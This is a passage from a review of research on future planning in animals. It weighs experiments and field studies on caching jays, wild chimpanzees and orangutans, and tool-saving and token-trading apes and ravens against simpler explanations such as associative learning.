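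| Compartment | Food on its three visits | Food expected on the next visit | Compensatory caching: store more | Future planning: store more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias (day 10) | Macadamias | Peanuts |
| B | Macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | Peanuts (day 11) | Peanuts | Macadamias |
| C | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias (day 12) | Macadamias | Peanuts |

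The predictions differ because the food in each compartment alternates over an odd number of visits. The food that has appeared there more often is also the one that appeared last, so the other food is due next. A bird that compensates for the past stores the rarer food, while a bird that plans stores the more common one, because that food will be missing. A jay that planned only for the next morning would store peanuts in A and nothing elsewhere.

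About three hours after the ninth visit, each jay could enter all three compartments, with 25 peanuts and 25 macadamia halves to store. It had 15 minutes and never got the chance to recover what it hid. To interpret the results, Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of how the birds distributed their caches. They scored each model by how probable it made the observed pattern:

P(n | M) = ∫ P(n | r) P(r | M) dr

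Here n is the number of items of each food that each bird stored in each compartment. M is the model, and r is a set of rates, the chances that an item goes to each combination of food and compartment. The formula averages over all the rates that a model permits. The planning models permit only rates that favour the foods and compartments in the planning column of the table, and the compensatory models permit only rates that favour those in the compensatory column. If birds store evenly, both kinds of model score badly, because most of the patterns they permit are uneven.

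In the best model, which had a probability of 0.997, the birds differed in which food they preferred to store, but the compartment made no difference. The best planning model had a probability of 0.0014, and compensatory caching had 0.00001. Planning ranked above compensatory caching only when the researchers included one jay, Lisbon. Without him, the order reversed.

Compensatory caching predicts an uneven spread, because a bird following this rule should store more food in the places where it has found less. These jays instead spread their caches evenly, as if the previous nine mornings had not affected their choices.

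The researchers suspected that the schedule had been too hard for the jays to follow, so they ran an easier, preregistered experiment. Each jay had only its preferred food, and the bowl in the compartment was full one morning and empty the next. A uniform distribution across compartments again fitted best, with a probability of 0.72, against 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. For example, the jay Caracas stored 7, 8 and 7 items in the three compartments, and Quito stored 9, 8 and 8.

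The evidence against compensatory caching is much weaker here than in the first experiment, because the uniform model was only four and a half times as probable as the compensatory one. The three jays that had started with an empty bowl stored food in a pattern that at least partly fitted the compensatory rule, while the three that had started with a full bowl stored it almost evenly. With only three birds in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

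Neither experiment supported either hypothesis, but each tested every bird only once. In the first, Quito stored nothing and Wellington stored one item, so a third of the sample contributed almost no data. Amodio and colleagues say their results are inconsistent with very large effects of planning or compensation, but that they could have missed smaller ones.

The birds also spent only 45 minutes in each compartment, spread over three visits, compared with six hours for Raby's scrub-jays. They lived in a group and could see other jays enter the same compartments. A wild jay that stores acorns is also unlikely to encounter a place where one food comes and goes every few days.

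The result is also difficult to treat as evidence against planning, because a bird could be capable of providing for a future it expects and still fail if it did not know which food was due. To show the predicted pattern, a jay had to work out two overlapping cycles from nine mornings and then store food accordingly. Many people would probably also miss the cycles if nobody told them to look for a pattern. The scrub-jays had a much easier prediction to make, since each compartment was the same every time.

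### A model that stores food without planning

In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner built a computer model of a food-storing bird and ran it through 28 published experiments. The simulated bird has a hunger level for each food, a memory of its caches, and a caching weight for each food at each site, which determines how readily it stores that food there.

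In a version of learning at recovery, the caching weight rises when the bird recovers good food from a site and falls when it finds the food spoiled or gone. The weight also rises slowly for any food the bird is hungry for while at the site, which is how the model accounts for Raby's experiments, in which the birds recovered nothing. A simulated jay is hungry in the compartment without breakfast, so its tendency to store food there grows. In the compartment with peanuts, it loses its appetite for peanuts but not for pellets, so it becomes more inclined to store pellets there. Hunger could therefore still explain the results of Raby's second experiment, which was designed to exclude that explanation, provided that hunger is specific to each food.

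This process could also help explain why Eurasian jays did not behave like scrub-jays. If the weights rise slowly, six hours in a compartment would change them far more than 45 minutes would. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, but it would explain the strong preference in one study and the even spread in the other without assuming that either species plans.

Brea and colleagues compared the model with one that plans by replaying sequences of remembered events before it decides where to store food. The planning model did no better. They conclude that learning without mental time travel is sufficient to explain the experiments, but this does not show that jays learn this way. They also fitted the model separately to each of the 28 experiments. With a single set of parameters for all of them, it could not capture how much the results varied. Separate fitting gave the model an easier task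 than a bird has, because a bird cannot be adjusted for each experiment. However, the planning model was also fitted separately and still did no better, so the existing data give little reason to prefer planning. The researchers have proposed a new experiment in which the two models should behave differently.

### Canada jays

If caching selects for planning, birds that depend more on their caches should plan at least as well as those that depend on them less. The Canada jay is a good species for testing this because it relies heavily on stored food in winter, when it may have as little as four hours a day to look for food. It lives all year in the cold forests of North America and stores hundreds of items a day in summer.

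Martin and colleagues gave Canada jays a version of Raby's breakfast test. *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) reports that the birds, unlike the scrub-jays, stored food where it was usually available. This counts against both planning and compensatory caching, since either would lead the birds to store more in the other place.

Brea and colleagues suggest that the study may have failed to reproduce the earlier result because it had only six birds. In their simulations, the model reproduced the main statistical results only about half the time with as many birds as in the original experiments, but 85 to 90 per cent of them with ten times as many. A small sample could easily explain finding no preference, but it explains finding the opposite preference less convincingly. Sample size is also a concern for Raby's study, which had eight birds in its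 first experiment. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* treats the scrub-jay finding as not having replicated in another corvid, but nobody yet knows whether the difference is due to the species or the samples.

If the difference is real, the idea that more caching brings more planning is wrong, or at least incomplete. One possible reason is that the Canada jay's problem is so regular. Winter comes every year, and a bird that stores as much as it can all summer will have enough food whether or not it mentally represents the coming winter. Because the problem recurs in every generation, food storage is a good candidate for specialisation, but foresight is also less necessary. Selection may have given the heaviest storers a strong urge to store and an excellent memory, so that they do not need to predict their future needs.

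Planning for the next morning might be more useful to a bird whose food supply changes from day to day. That would fit with scrub-jays planning and Canada jays not, but it is a guess made after seeing the results. Testing it would require a range of species that differ in how predictable their food is, and many more birds of each species.

### Whether jays could plan for anything else

Suppose that, in a larger experiment, sixty scrub-jays had enough time to learn a schedule like Amodio's and stored exactly the food each compartment was about to lack. This would show that they can predict a particular shortage and provide for it. But jays whose foresight works only for food storage would pass this test, as would jays with a general ability to plan, so the result could not distinguish between the two views, however many foods and delays the researchers tried.

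The same limitation affects research on memory in these birds. Davies and Clayton note that most of the evidence for memory of what, where and when in birds comes from caching species tested on caching. They say evidence for a more general ability may be scarce because researchers have focused on natural behaviour, which is efficient to study, or because the birds' memory really differs from human memory.

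Scrub-jays have been difficult to test outside caching. When researchers gave them tasks based on Aesop's fable, in which a bird drops objects into a tube of water to raise floating food, the jays were not motivated to take part. Their flexibility may be restricted to caching, or the task may have meant nothing to them. Because the jays did not try, these tests provide little evidence about what they could do.

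Studies of ravens have been more informative. Ravens have saved tools and tokens for later use, which helps test whether their planning ability is general in a way that food caching alone cannot.

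## Planning routes and tool use in the wild

Apes do not store food, but their foresight could still be a specialised ability that evolved for finding ripe fruit. In 1981 the anthropologist Katharine Milton suggested that the search for fruit was a major selection pressure on primate brain size, according to *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter* (2024) by Hirsch, Kays and colleagues. Ripe fruit is scattered through the forest and does not last long. An ape that remembers which trees are in fruit, and reaches them before its competitors, should eat better than one that searches at random.

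Janmaat (2019), in *What animals do not do or fail to find*, explains why finding food is hard for chimpanzees. Those in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire spend 85 per cent of their feeding time on ripe fruit. In some chimpanzee territories, trees with ripe edible fruit are 17 times rarer than trees with unripe fruit. Chimpanzees cannot rely on mature leaves or highly toxic seeds when fruit is scarce, as some monkeys do, and they use more energy than monkeys do when travelling long distances on the ground.

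The problem is also less regular than storing food for the winter, since the best fruit tree one week may be bare the next. In *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013) expect planning to evolve for this kind of problem because the animal's destination keeps changing and travel takes a lot of energy.

The fruit hypothesis concerns only how foresight evolved in apes, so even if it is right, apes may now use it for other purposes.

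### Chimpanzees and the next morning's figs

In a 2014 study of how Taï chimpanzees get their breakfast, Karline Janmaat, Christophe Boesch and their colleagues followed five adult females for 275 full days, during three periods when fruit was scarce. They recorded where each female slept, when she left her nest and where she ate.

The researchers compared breakfasts of very short-lived fruit, such as figs, with breakfasts of longer-lasting fruit. According to Janmaat, more animal species eat figs than any other genus of plant. Her team found monkeys, hornbills and squirrels more often in fig trees than in the chimpanzees' other feeding trees, so a chimpanzee that arrives late may find little fruit left.

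The female chimpanzees left their nests earlier, often before sunrise, when they were going to eat short-lived fruit, especially if the tree was far away. They also built their nests more in the direction of the next day's breakfast when it was going to be this kind of fruit. The Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig* notes that the analysis controlled for simpler explanations, such as the weather.

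The most informative result is that females left earlier for distant trees than for near ones, which a habit of rising early in the fig season would not explain. The sight of fruit is also an unlikely trigger, because a female cannot see a distant tree in the dark. Smells and the calls of other animals are harder to rule out, but other observations of Taï females suggest that memory guides them. Females travelled farther to reach trees where they had previously given food calls and rejected little fruit. Observers measured this distance from the female's last clear change of direction to the point where she could first have detected the tree.

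The position of the nests is weaker evidence. A female may set out for a fig tree in the afternoon, stop when it gets dark and carry on in the morning. Her nest would then be on the way to the tree even if she had not chosen the site for that reason. She may also still want figs when she builds the nest, so the result does not show that she is providing for a need she does not yet feel.

Early starts might also lead females to choose figs, rather than the reverse. A female that wakes early for some other reason might go to a fig tree because she has a chance of getting there first. She would still be taking her competitors into account, but she would not have planned her departure the night before. Only an experiment, such as changing which trees had fruit, could fully exclude this explanation.

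The study is also small and difficult to repeat. Janmaat told National Geographic that her team sometimes could not find the females in the morning because gunfire from poachers had made the chimpanzees move their nests. In her 2019 review, she counted seven studies of chimpanzees' planning for a future motivational state in captivity, but only this one in the wild.

### Orangutan calls and the next day's travel

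An adult male orangutan with fully grown cheek pads gives "long calls", which carry more than a kilometre and last about 80 seconds on average. He faces the same way throughout each call. Females use the calls to stay within earshot of the dominant male, probably because other males harass them less when he is near. Van Schaik and colleagues reasoned that females could do this best if the male called in the direction he was about to travel.

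They analysed 1,169 calls by 15 males in a Sumatran swamp forest. For each call, they measured the angle between the direction the male faced and the direction from the calling site to his later positions. The angle ranges from 0° to 180°, so it should average 90° if calling and travel are unrelated. After the first spontaneous call of the day, the median angle was 45° an hour later and 59° after five hours, and it stayed significantly below 90° for eight hours.

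The researchers tested whether the direction persisted overnight using 41 spontaneous calls that males gave just before settling in their nests. The median angle from the call's direction was about 50° at eight the next morning and again at four in the afternoon, some 22 hours after the call. The males went roughly the way they had called much more often than chance would predict, though they were far from following a straight line.

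Eighteen of the evening calls pointed more than 45° away from the male's direction of travel during the last hour, yet these still predicted his movements reasonably well until three the next afternoon. This suggests that males were not simply calling in the direction they were already going and continuing that way in the morning. The result also held on days when a male gave no new call early in the morning, so he did not seem to need a reminder. Males often made a detour first, probably to feed, and later resumed the direction of the call. They did not return to the place where they had called, so a cue at that place cannot explain the direction they took.

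A learned route is harder to rule out. Van Schaik and colleagues note that males' destinations change from day to day, which counts against a single fixed route. But a male with several customary routes might call along whichever one he was about to take. The researchers also excluded calls that followed a disturbance, such as a falling tree or the activity of another orangutan within 50 metres. Males could still have responded to more distant cues. For example, a male that heard a female far off in the evening could call towards her and go there in the morning.

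The evidence for overnight planning also depends heavily on one animal, the dominant male, who gave 30 of the 41 evening calls. The pattern may still well be common to male orangutans. A statistical model that allowed for differences between individuals gave usable results for only five of the ten times of day tested, and the effect was significant at two of those five, noon and one o'clock. Simpler tests, which treated the calls as independent, found the effect at all or nearly all ten times.

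Other orangutans responded to the calls the next day. In 13 cases, females set off broadly towards where they had heard the evening call, and in seven cases other males had moved farther from the caller by ten in the morning. These responses suggest that the calls are useful to listeners, but they do not show how the caller chose his direction, because a call could be just as useful if he was following a habit.

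### Tools carried to termite nests

Tool use is a more visible sign of preparation, because an ape that arrives with a tool must have obtained it beforehand. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Stephanie Musgrave and her colleagues studied chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo. They examined about 25 hours of video from cameras at termite nests, and recordings of chimpanzees gathering honey and water.

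The chimpanzees extract termites from mounds with a fishing probe, a plant stem whose end they fray into a brush. For underground nests, they first have to make a tunnel with a strong puncturing stick, then insert the probe. The probes wilt quickly, but the sticks last for weeks or months, and the chimpanzees leave them at the nests.

If chimpanzees plan, they should bring the tools they are unlikely to find on arrival. They brought 190 of the 239 fishing probes but only 8 of the 42 puncturing sticks, since they usually picked up a stick already at the nest. They never brought the twigs they sometimes use to reopen holes in a mound, where suitable twigs seem to be plentiful. On seven occasions a chimpanzee arrived at an underground nest with both a stick and a probe. No chimpanzee brought a puncturing stick to a mound, where it would have been useless.

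The simplest alternative is that a chimpanzee sees the nest, collects a tool and comes back. Musgrave and her colleagues acknowledge that their cameras often missed the start of the journey, so they could not always tell whether the animal had seen the nest first. In some recordings the nest could not be seen from where the chimpanzee appeared, and other observers have seen chimpanzees carry tools from one nest to another. The sight of a nest therefore probably does not prompt every case, but these observations are not enough to tell how many it explains.

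Chimpanzees could also learn to associate tools with places. A chimpanzee that has often caught termites with a probe may pick one up when it sets out for a nest, without considering what it will need there. Only the eight puncturing sticks are evidence that the chimpanzees matched the tool to the nest, because a probe works at both kinds of nest. Even then, years of experience could have taught them to take a stick to certain places. Adults and subadults arrived with 85 per cent of their probes and juveniles with 61 per cent, as expected if the habit takes time to learn, though foresight may also improve with age.

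Nut-cracking is harder to explain by simple learning. Chimpanzees at Taï carry stone or wooden hammers to anvils that they cannot see from where they start. Van Schaik and colleagues object that such an animal may already want nuts and have learned to associate hammers with them. But the chimpanzees prefer heavy hammers when the anvil is close and lighter ones when it is farther away. This association does not explain the preference, because the animal also has to take account of how far it is going.

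Musgrave and her colleagues classify the termite-gathering as at least planning for a current need, since the chimpanzee may already be hungry when it collects the probe. Collecting the probe is still planning if the chimpanzee chooses it because of what it expects to do at the nest. But the study does not show that a chimpanzee would collect a probe for a nest it intended to visit the next day.

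### Nests and the coming night's weather

Nest building is one way to test whether foresight in apes extends beyond food. Chimpanzees build a new nest every evening, and a cold night gives them a reason to build a warmer one. In *Thermal adaptation and the potential anticipation of overnight weather*, Al-Razi, Muhayeyezu and colleagues (2026) asked whether chimpanzees in a cool mountain forest in Rwanda built their nests to suit the weather at nesting time or the weather later that night.

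Overnight weather explained more of the variation than evening weather did in 9 of the 14 features of chimpanzee nests and nest sites. For example, the chimpanzees built thicker nests before colder nights. But most of the differences were small, and the largest was in which side of a hill the chimpanzees chose, which evening weather explained better.

A chimpanzee could do all this by responding to conditions at nesting time. Temperatures at nesting time and overnight were strongly correlated (r = 0.71), so an animal that builds a thick nest because it already feels cold will usually be prepared for a cold night. The researchers also found that chimpanzees nested at higher elevations on colder nights, but they measured the weather at the nest sites, and high ground tends to be colder anyway.

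Even a clear advantage for overnight weather would not establish planning. Some birds respond to changes in air pressure that precede a storm, and golden-winged warblers have left their breeding territories up to 24 hours before severe weather. A chimpanzee might likewise build a deeper nest when the humidity or pressure changes, whether or not the animal represents the night ahead. Al-Razi and colleagues accept that their data do not settle the matter. The study provides little evidence that apes' foresight extends beyond food.

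### Fruit-eating, brain size and efficient routes

Comparisons between species also test the fruit hypothesis. Spider monkeys and howler monkeys are similar in size, but in northwestern Costa Rica spider monkeys spend up to 78 per cent of their foraging time on fruit, while howlers can spend up to 77 per cent of theirs on leaves. *ASPM and the Evolution of Cerebral Cortical Size* notes that researchers have linked the spider monkey's relatively large brain to the advantage of remembering where and when fruit is available. DeCasien, Williams and Higham reported in 2017 that diet predicts brain size across primates but sociality does not, and they attributed the growth of primate brains mainly to selection for more efficient foraging. Other researchers have linked larger primate brains to social life instead.

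Even a reliable correlation between eating fruit and brain size could have another cause. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and fruit provides energy in an easily digestible form. Fruit may therefore have allowed some primates to support large brains that evolved for other reasons.

Hirsch and colleagues tested an assumption behind the foraging explanation, that animals with larger brains find more efficient routes between fruit trees. They worked on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, in a season when the local fruit-eating mammals rely mainly on one tree, *Dipteryx oleifera*. The researchers mapped almost all the fruit using drone photographs of the trees in flower. They tracked 42 animals of four species with collars that recorded location every four minutes. Two of the species were monkeys, and the other two, kinkajous and coatis, belong to the raccoon family and have smaller brains.

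The researchers defined efficiency as

path efficiency = time active in *Dipteryx* trees / distance travelled that day

An animal scores well on efficiency if it gets a lot of feeding time for little travel. The last column of the table divides each species' average feeding time by the average distance it travelled. This is only a rough estimate of efficiency, because the researchers calculated efficiency separately for each day.

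| Species | Animals | Brain (g) | Active minutes in fruit trees per day | Distance per day (km) | Minutes per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys | 8 | 70 | 83 | 3.5 | 24 |
| Spider monkeys | 8 | 105 | 119 | 3.1 | 39 |
| Kinkajous | 11 | 33 | 76 | 2.9 | 26 |
| Coatis | 15 | 44 | 138 | 3.5 | 39 |

The monkeys were not significantly more efficient. Coatis did about as well as spider monkeys, whose brains are more than twice as heavy, and capuchins, which have the largest brains of the four for their body size, had the lowest ratio in the table. The monkeys also had no advantage in the first two or four hours, when all the animals should have been hungriest. This counts against the possibility that large-brained animals find food quickly and spend the rest of the day on other things.

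This is good evidence against the assumption that larger brains produce better routes between fruit trees, at least for these species in this season. It does not show that the animals travelled without knowledge, since they visited about 4 to 12 *Dipteryx* trees a day on average, whereas simulated animals moving at random met fewer than one. Small-brained mammals can evidently find scattered fruit well, so the need to find it does not by itself explain why some primates have large brains.

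The measure has weaknesses, several of which Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge. It counts minutes in a tree, not fruit eaten, so a species that feeds quickly will look inefficient. A capuchin may also use more energy climbing a kilometre than a coati uses walking one. And since most of the fruit came from one kind of tree, the animals had less need to judge which of many species would be ripe on a given day. Hirsch and colleagues allow that larger brains could help animals time their visits. The Panama study did not test this skill, which the Taï chimpanzees seem to use when they leave early for figs.

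*Where and what?* links fruit-eating to more efficient foraging in three semi-free-ranging primate species. This is compatible with the Panama result, because eating fruit could favour efficient foraging without requiring a larger brain.

Efficient routes are also a poor measure of planning. Hirsch and colleagues cite work by Charles Janson and others in which capuchins found fairly efficient paths by following simple decision rules, with no sign of advanced route planning. An animal that always goes to the nearest tree with fruit may travel efficiently without thinking beyond that tree, while an ape that plans where to eat the next morning may walk a long way to get there. The Panama study weakens one account of why large brains evolved, but it provides little evidence about whether apes plan, and it included no apes.

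### Why planning in the wild does not show how general it is

Van Schaik and colleagues argue that apes can plan for more than one goal, contrary to what Premack's view of animal competences would suggest. They base this on the orangutan calls together with apes' tool-saving in captivity. A male that calls before travelling may be seeking females or avoiding rivals as well as looking for fruit, so if he is planning, he is probably planning for more than food.

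Wild apes have had to find fruit, mates and safe places to sleep in every generation, so natural selection could have produced a separate ability for each. Alternatively, they may have one ability to keep a distant place in mind and travel to it. This ability could guide a chimpanzee to figs or termites and an orangutan to females, but it would handle only information about places and be no use for problems that don't involve travel.

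Field studies cannot easily distinguish these possibilities from general planning, because researchers look for foresight where it would benefit the animal. As with jays and caching, more observations of chimpanzees and figs could make the evidence for planning much stronger without showing how general that planning is.

Wild animals sometimes meet new problems. For example, if chimpanzees began to raid a newly planted field and timed their visits for when the farmer was away, that would be better evidence of flexibility than another early trip to a fig tree for breakfast. But it would still concern food and travel, and the chimpanzees might have learned the farmer's routine by trial and error.

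Experiments can present problems less like those an animal faces in the wild, but a failure may then reflect the test rather than the animal's ability. Janmaat describes early experiments that suggested monkeys could remember only a few food locations, and only briefly. Menzel and a colleague then introduced tamarins, which are small monkeys, to new locations one at a time and waited 24 hours before each test. This is closer to how wild monkeys encounter new fruit. The tamarins remembered up to 30 locations, for as long as 77 days.

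## Planning tests in tasks the species does not meet in nature

In a transfer test, which takes an animal outside its natural tasks, general foresight should still work and a specialised ability should not.

The basic design goes back to Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees in the early twentieth century. His chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a hanging banana, but they could always see both the boxes and the banana. Kabadayi describes an experiment that Köhler proposed but never ran. A hungry ape would spend time in a room full of boxes and later enter a second room where food hung out of reach, with no way back to the boxes. Köhler wanted to know whether, after a few rounds, the ape would bring a box with it.

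Most modern versions of these tests follow the "spoon test", which the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed in 2005. The name comes from an Estonian story about a girl who dreams of a party where guests are eating chocolate pudding. She cannot have any because she has not brought a spoon, so the next night she goes to bed holding one. An animal passes if it takes an object from one place to use in another, when nothing except the object itself could remind it of the problem.

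### Why researchers asked for new tasks and first trials

In 2010 Suddendorf and Corballis set out stricter requirements, which Kabadayi summarises:

1. The test should use single trials, so that the animal has to act on its memory of a particular event.
2. The problem should be new, so that neither an innate response nor earlier training supplies the answer.
3. The choice and its consequence should occur at different times and places, so that the animal needs long-term memory.
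4. The problems should come from a range of domains, so that a behavioural predisposition cannot explain every success.

The concern about predispositions came partly from research on rats. A rat that falls ill some time after eating a new food will avoid that food, but this does not mean that it can connect other events that are as far apart in time. Suddendorf and Corballis argued that jays might have an equally narrow ability to connect storing food with its later benefits. Suddendorf called such abilities "laser-beam cognition".

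The first trial matters because the animal has not yet experienced the consequences of its choice. An ape that takes the right tool on the tenth trial may just be repeating the choice that earned it food on the previous nine. Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence* notes that four-year-old children can choose the right key for a box they have never seen, using their experience of similar boxes elsewhere. Animals typically need repeated exposure to the same materials in the same setting.

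Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, reply that it is unrealistic to expect animals to pass on a single trial. In one of the studies they review, experimenters told children that they could take one of four keys back to a room with a locked box. Of the four-year-olds, 65 per cent chose the right key, compared with 29 per cent of the three-year-olds, who did not do significantly better than chance. Experimenters cannot tell an ape that it will go back to the room, so it may leave the tool behind on the first trial because it has no reason to expect the apparatus to be available again. A first-trial failure is therefore weak evidence that the ape cannot plan.

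### Apes that saved tools

Scarf and colleagues compiled the results of three tool-saving experiments with apes and one with monkeys. They counted a trial as successful only if the animal chose a suitable tool, took it away and brought it back after the delay.

| Animals | Delay | Successful trials for each animal | Animals that succeeded on the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bonobos | 60 minutes | 2, 5 and 7 of 16 | 1 |
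| 3 orangutans | 60 minutes | 6, 7 and 15 of 16 | 2 |
| 2 chimpanzees | 70 minutes | 11 and 12 of 14 | 2 |
| 1 orangutan | 70 minutes | 11 of 14 | 0 |
| 10 chimpanzees | 60 minutes | 5, 5 and 7 of 17; none for the other seven | 0 |
| 6 long-tailed macaques | 5 minutes | None of 17 | 0 |

The first two rows come from Mulcahy and Call's 2006 experiment. The apes could see the baited apparatus but not reach it, and had five minutes to choose from two suitable and six unsuitable tools. They then left the room, and the experimenters removed any tools that remained. An hour later the apes could return and use the apparatus.

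Scarf and colleagues object that seeing the apparatus could have prompted the choice. *Apes save tools for future use* reports a further experiment in which apes could succeed without seeing the apparatus while choosing. The individual differences are harder to interpret. Dokana, an orangutan, failed only on her second trial, while Joey, a bonobo, succeeded just twice.

Mathias Osvath and Helena Osvath published the second ape experiment in 2008. They taught two chimpanzees and an orangutan to suck fruit soup from an apparatus through a plastic hose. Each ape then chose one of four objects in a room where it could not see the apparatus. All three usually took the hose and brought it back about an hour later. They did about as well when one of the four objects was a grape, so they were willing to give up food they could have eaten immediately.

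In the third experiment, also from 2008, Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck gave ten chimpanzees the chance to save a hook for pulling in a bottle of juice. Their paper's title describes the result as a success, but Scarf and colleagues see little evidence that the chimpanzees could do the task. Seven never did it, and the other three succeeded on fewer than half of their trials.

The first trials provide little support for planning in apes. Five of the 19 apes succeeded on their first attempt. Scarf and colleagues put the probability of success by chance at about one in eight, because an ape has a one-in-four chance of choosing a suitable tool and a one-in-two chance of bringing it back. Two or three of the 19 would therefore be expected to succeed by chance. Some apes also improved in a way that suggests learning. The bonobo Kuno failed on his first six trials and succeeded on seven of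 the next ten, although he may have been learning that the apparatus would be available again rather than forming a habit.

Scarf and colleagues doubt that associative learning explains the results. They argue that it should produce similar scores in all the apes, and that scores should fall over time because choosing the tool brings no immediate reward. Neither argument is strong. Apes can differ in how fast they learn and how much they want the food. The tool also brought food at the end of each successful trial, which gave the apes some reason to keep choosing it.

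These tasks also differ in how far they are from natural behaviour. Saving a hook resembles the way wild chimpanzees carry probes to termite nests, whereas bonobos rarely use tools in the wild.

### Apes that traded tokens

Trading with humans is further from anything apes do in the wild. Dufour and Sterck also tested whether their chimpanzees would save a token to trade for food an hour later. The chimpanzees failed, although they had often traded the same kind of object for food without a delay.

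*Great apes can defer exchange* reports a partial replication with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at a Swedish zoo. The apes needed only 5 to 14 training trials to learn to trade a metal strip for about a fifth of a banana. In the main test, one experimenter let an ape choose one of four objects from a tray, and another asked for the strip 15 minutes later in a different place. The chimpanzee Manda completed the exchange in 9 of 13 trials and the orangutan Naong in 11 of 13. The other orangutan, Dunja, chose the strip in 11 of 14 trials but never traded it, because the male took it from her each time.

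The fourth ape, a chimpanzee called Maria-Magdalena, refused the tray. In a second version, the apes could enter a room and take as many of the objects as they liked. Maria-Magdalena completed the exchange in 7 of 12 trials and Manda in 6 of 12. Naong completed it in 7 of the 8 trials in which he entered the room, and Dunja never entered.

Naong and Maria-Magdalena had also taken part in the experiment with the hose. The same animals saved both a tool and a token, which is better evidence of a general ability than two groups each passing one test.

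The zoo apes may have succeeded because they were used to trading. Their keepers regularly exchange food for objects that should not be in the enclosure, so the apes had learned that people are reliable trading partners. A chimpanzee without this experience might be able to plan and still not expect a person to trade an hour later. This could explain why Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees failed, which Suddendorf and Corballis had taken as a sign that ape foresight was limited. In a later study by Marie Bourjade and colleagues, bonobos and orangutans succeeded at delayed exchange while chimpanzees did markedly worse, so experience may not be the only reason for the difference.

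### Monkeys that did not save anything

The macaques in the table failed all 102 of their trials, despite waiting only five minutes. Kabadayi notes that the same monkeys readily solved the problem when the tool and the food were in view. Their difficulty was therefore with the gap in time and space, not with using the tool. Tonkean macaques and brown capuchins also mostly failed delayed exchange.

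Scarf and colleagues use the monkeys' failures to argue that the apes' success takes more than associative learning. Monkeys are good at associative learning, so if it were enough to pass these tests, they should do as well as apes. But the monkeys may have failed for other reasons, and Scarf and colleagues accept that more studies are needed to rule these out. *Great apes can defer exchange* also notes that the long-tailed macaques did save tools after extensive shaping, in which a trainer rewards successive steps towards the desired behaviour. Training can therefore lead an animal to save tools, so one that does it after many trials has not necessarily planned.

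### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath adapted the ape tests for five hand-raised adult ravens. Four took part in each condition of the first experiment, because one male was too afraid of the tool apparatus and one female had not been trained to barter.

In the tool condition, each raven had five trials in which to learn that a stone of a certain size released food from an apparatus. It could also find out that some other objects did not work. The next day, it met the baited apparatus when it had no stone, then saw the experimenters take the apparatus away. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The experimenters brought the apparatus back 15 minutes later. Each bird made 14 of these choices, but met the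 baited apparatus without having a stone only before the first.

For the bartering condition, the birds practised exchanging a bottle cap for food 35 times. The experimenter then asked for the cap when the birds did not have one. An hour later, a person who had never bartered with them offered a tray with the cap and three other objects three times in a row, so each bird could collect up to three caps. The trading partner arrived 15 minutes later, at a place the birds could not see from where they had chosen. Over 12 trials each, the four birds chose the cap 143 times out of 144.

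Kabadayi and Osvath then ran three more experiments. In one, the birds had to wait 17 hours, until the next day. In the other two, the tray also held a piece of food that the birds could eat immediately but liked less than the later reward.

| Experiment | Tool condition | Bartering condition |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 4 birds; each used the stone successfully in 8 to 12 of 14 trials | 4 birds; exchanged 77.6% of the caps they chose |
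| 17-hour delay | 3 birds; 88.8% success | 4 birds; 95.8% success |
| 15-minute delay, food on the tray | 3 birds; chose the stone in 73.8% of trials | 4 birds; chose the cap in 73.2% of trials |
| Later reward closer, food on the tray | 3 birds; chose and used the stone in 100% of trials | 4 birds; chose and used the cap in 100% of trials |

Only three birds took the later tool tests because a female called None had found a way to open the apparatus without a stone. When the tray held food but no stone or cap, every bird took the food every time. So the ravens wanted the food, but usually passed it up when they could take something that would get them a better reward.

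In the last experiment, the birds walked past the apparatus or the trading partner on their way to the tray, and the wait was shorter. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the stone and cap were valuable in themselves, the ravens should have chosen them equally often whatever the delay. The ravens chose them more often when the wait was shorter, which suggests that they took the future use into account.

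Three of the ravens took part in both conditions of the first experiment and two took part in only one, for a total of eight first trials. The birds chose the right object in all eight trials and later used it successfully in six. Four of the five birds succeeded in their first task, before they had experienced the delay or its outcome. The ravens did much better on first trials than the apes.

If the birds had picked at random from four objects, the probability of eight correct choices would be

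(1/4)⁸ ≈ 0.000015

The ravens were clearly not guessing, but this calculation does not rule out a preference formed in training, because the birds had already used the stone and the cap to get food. The first trials were a new test of saving the objects, but not of recognising which ones were useful.

### From the results to general planning

Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens are "domain-general planners on par with apes". Their conclusion depends on four premises:

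1. The ravens chose the objects because they expected to use them later.
2. They had no evolved readiness that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Using a tool and bartering belong to different domains.
4. Five birds are enough to support a claim about ravens.

The main objection to the claim that the ravens planned is that they may have chosen the stone and the cap only because these had brought food before. The effect of delay is the best reply, but a reminder of the reward could also explain it. In the last experiment, the ravens had a shorter wait, but they had also just passed the apparatus or the trading partner. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let the birds walk past the apparatus and then make them wait the full 15 minutes. Kabadayi also allows that the tray of objects may have triggered the birds' memory of the task. This would be compatible with planning, since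 a reminder can lead an animal to think of a future use, but the ravens may need such a reminder to plan.

The ravens may have had a predisposition that helped them in these tasks. Ravens cache a lot of food, and the tested birds saved the stones and caps in the same way. Young ravens also tend to push objects into crevices and cover them. The tasks were therefore more like the ravens' natural behaviour than the words "tool use" and "bartering" suggest.

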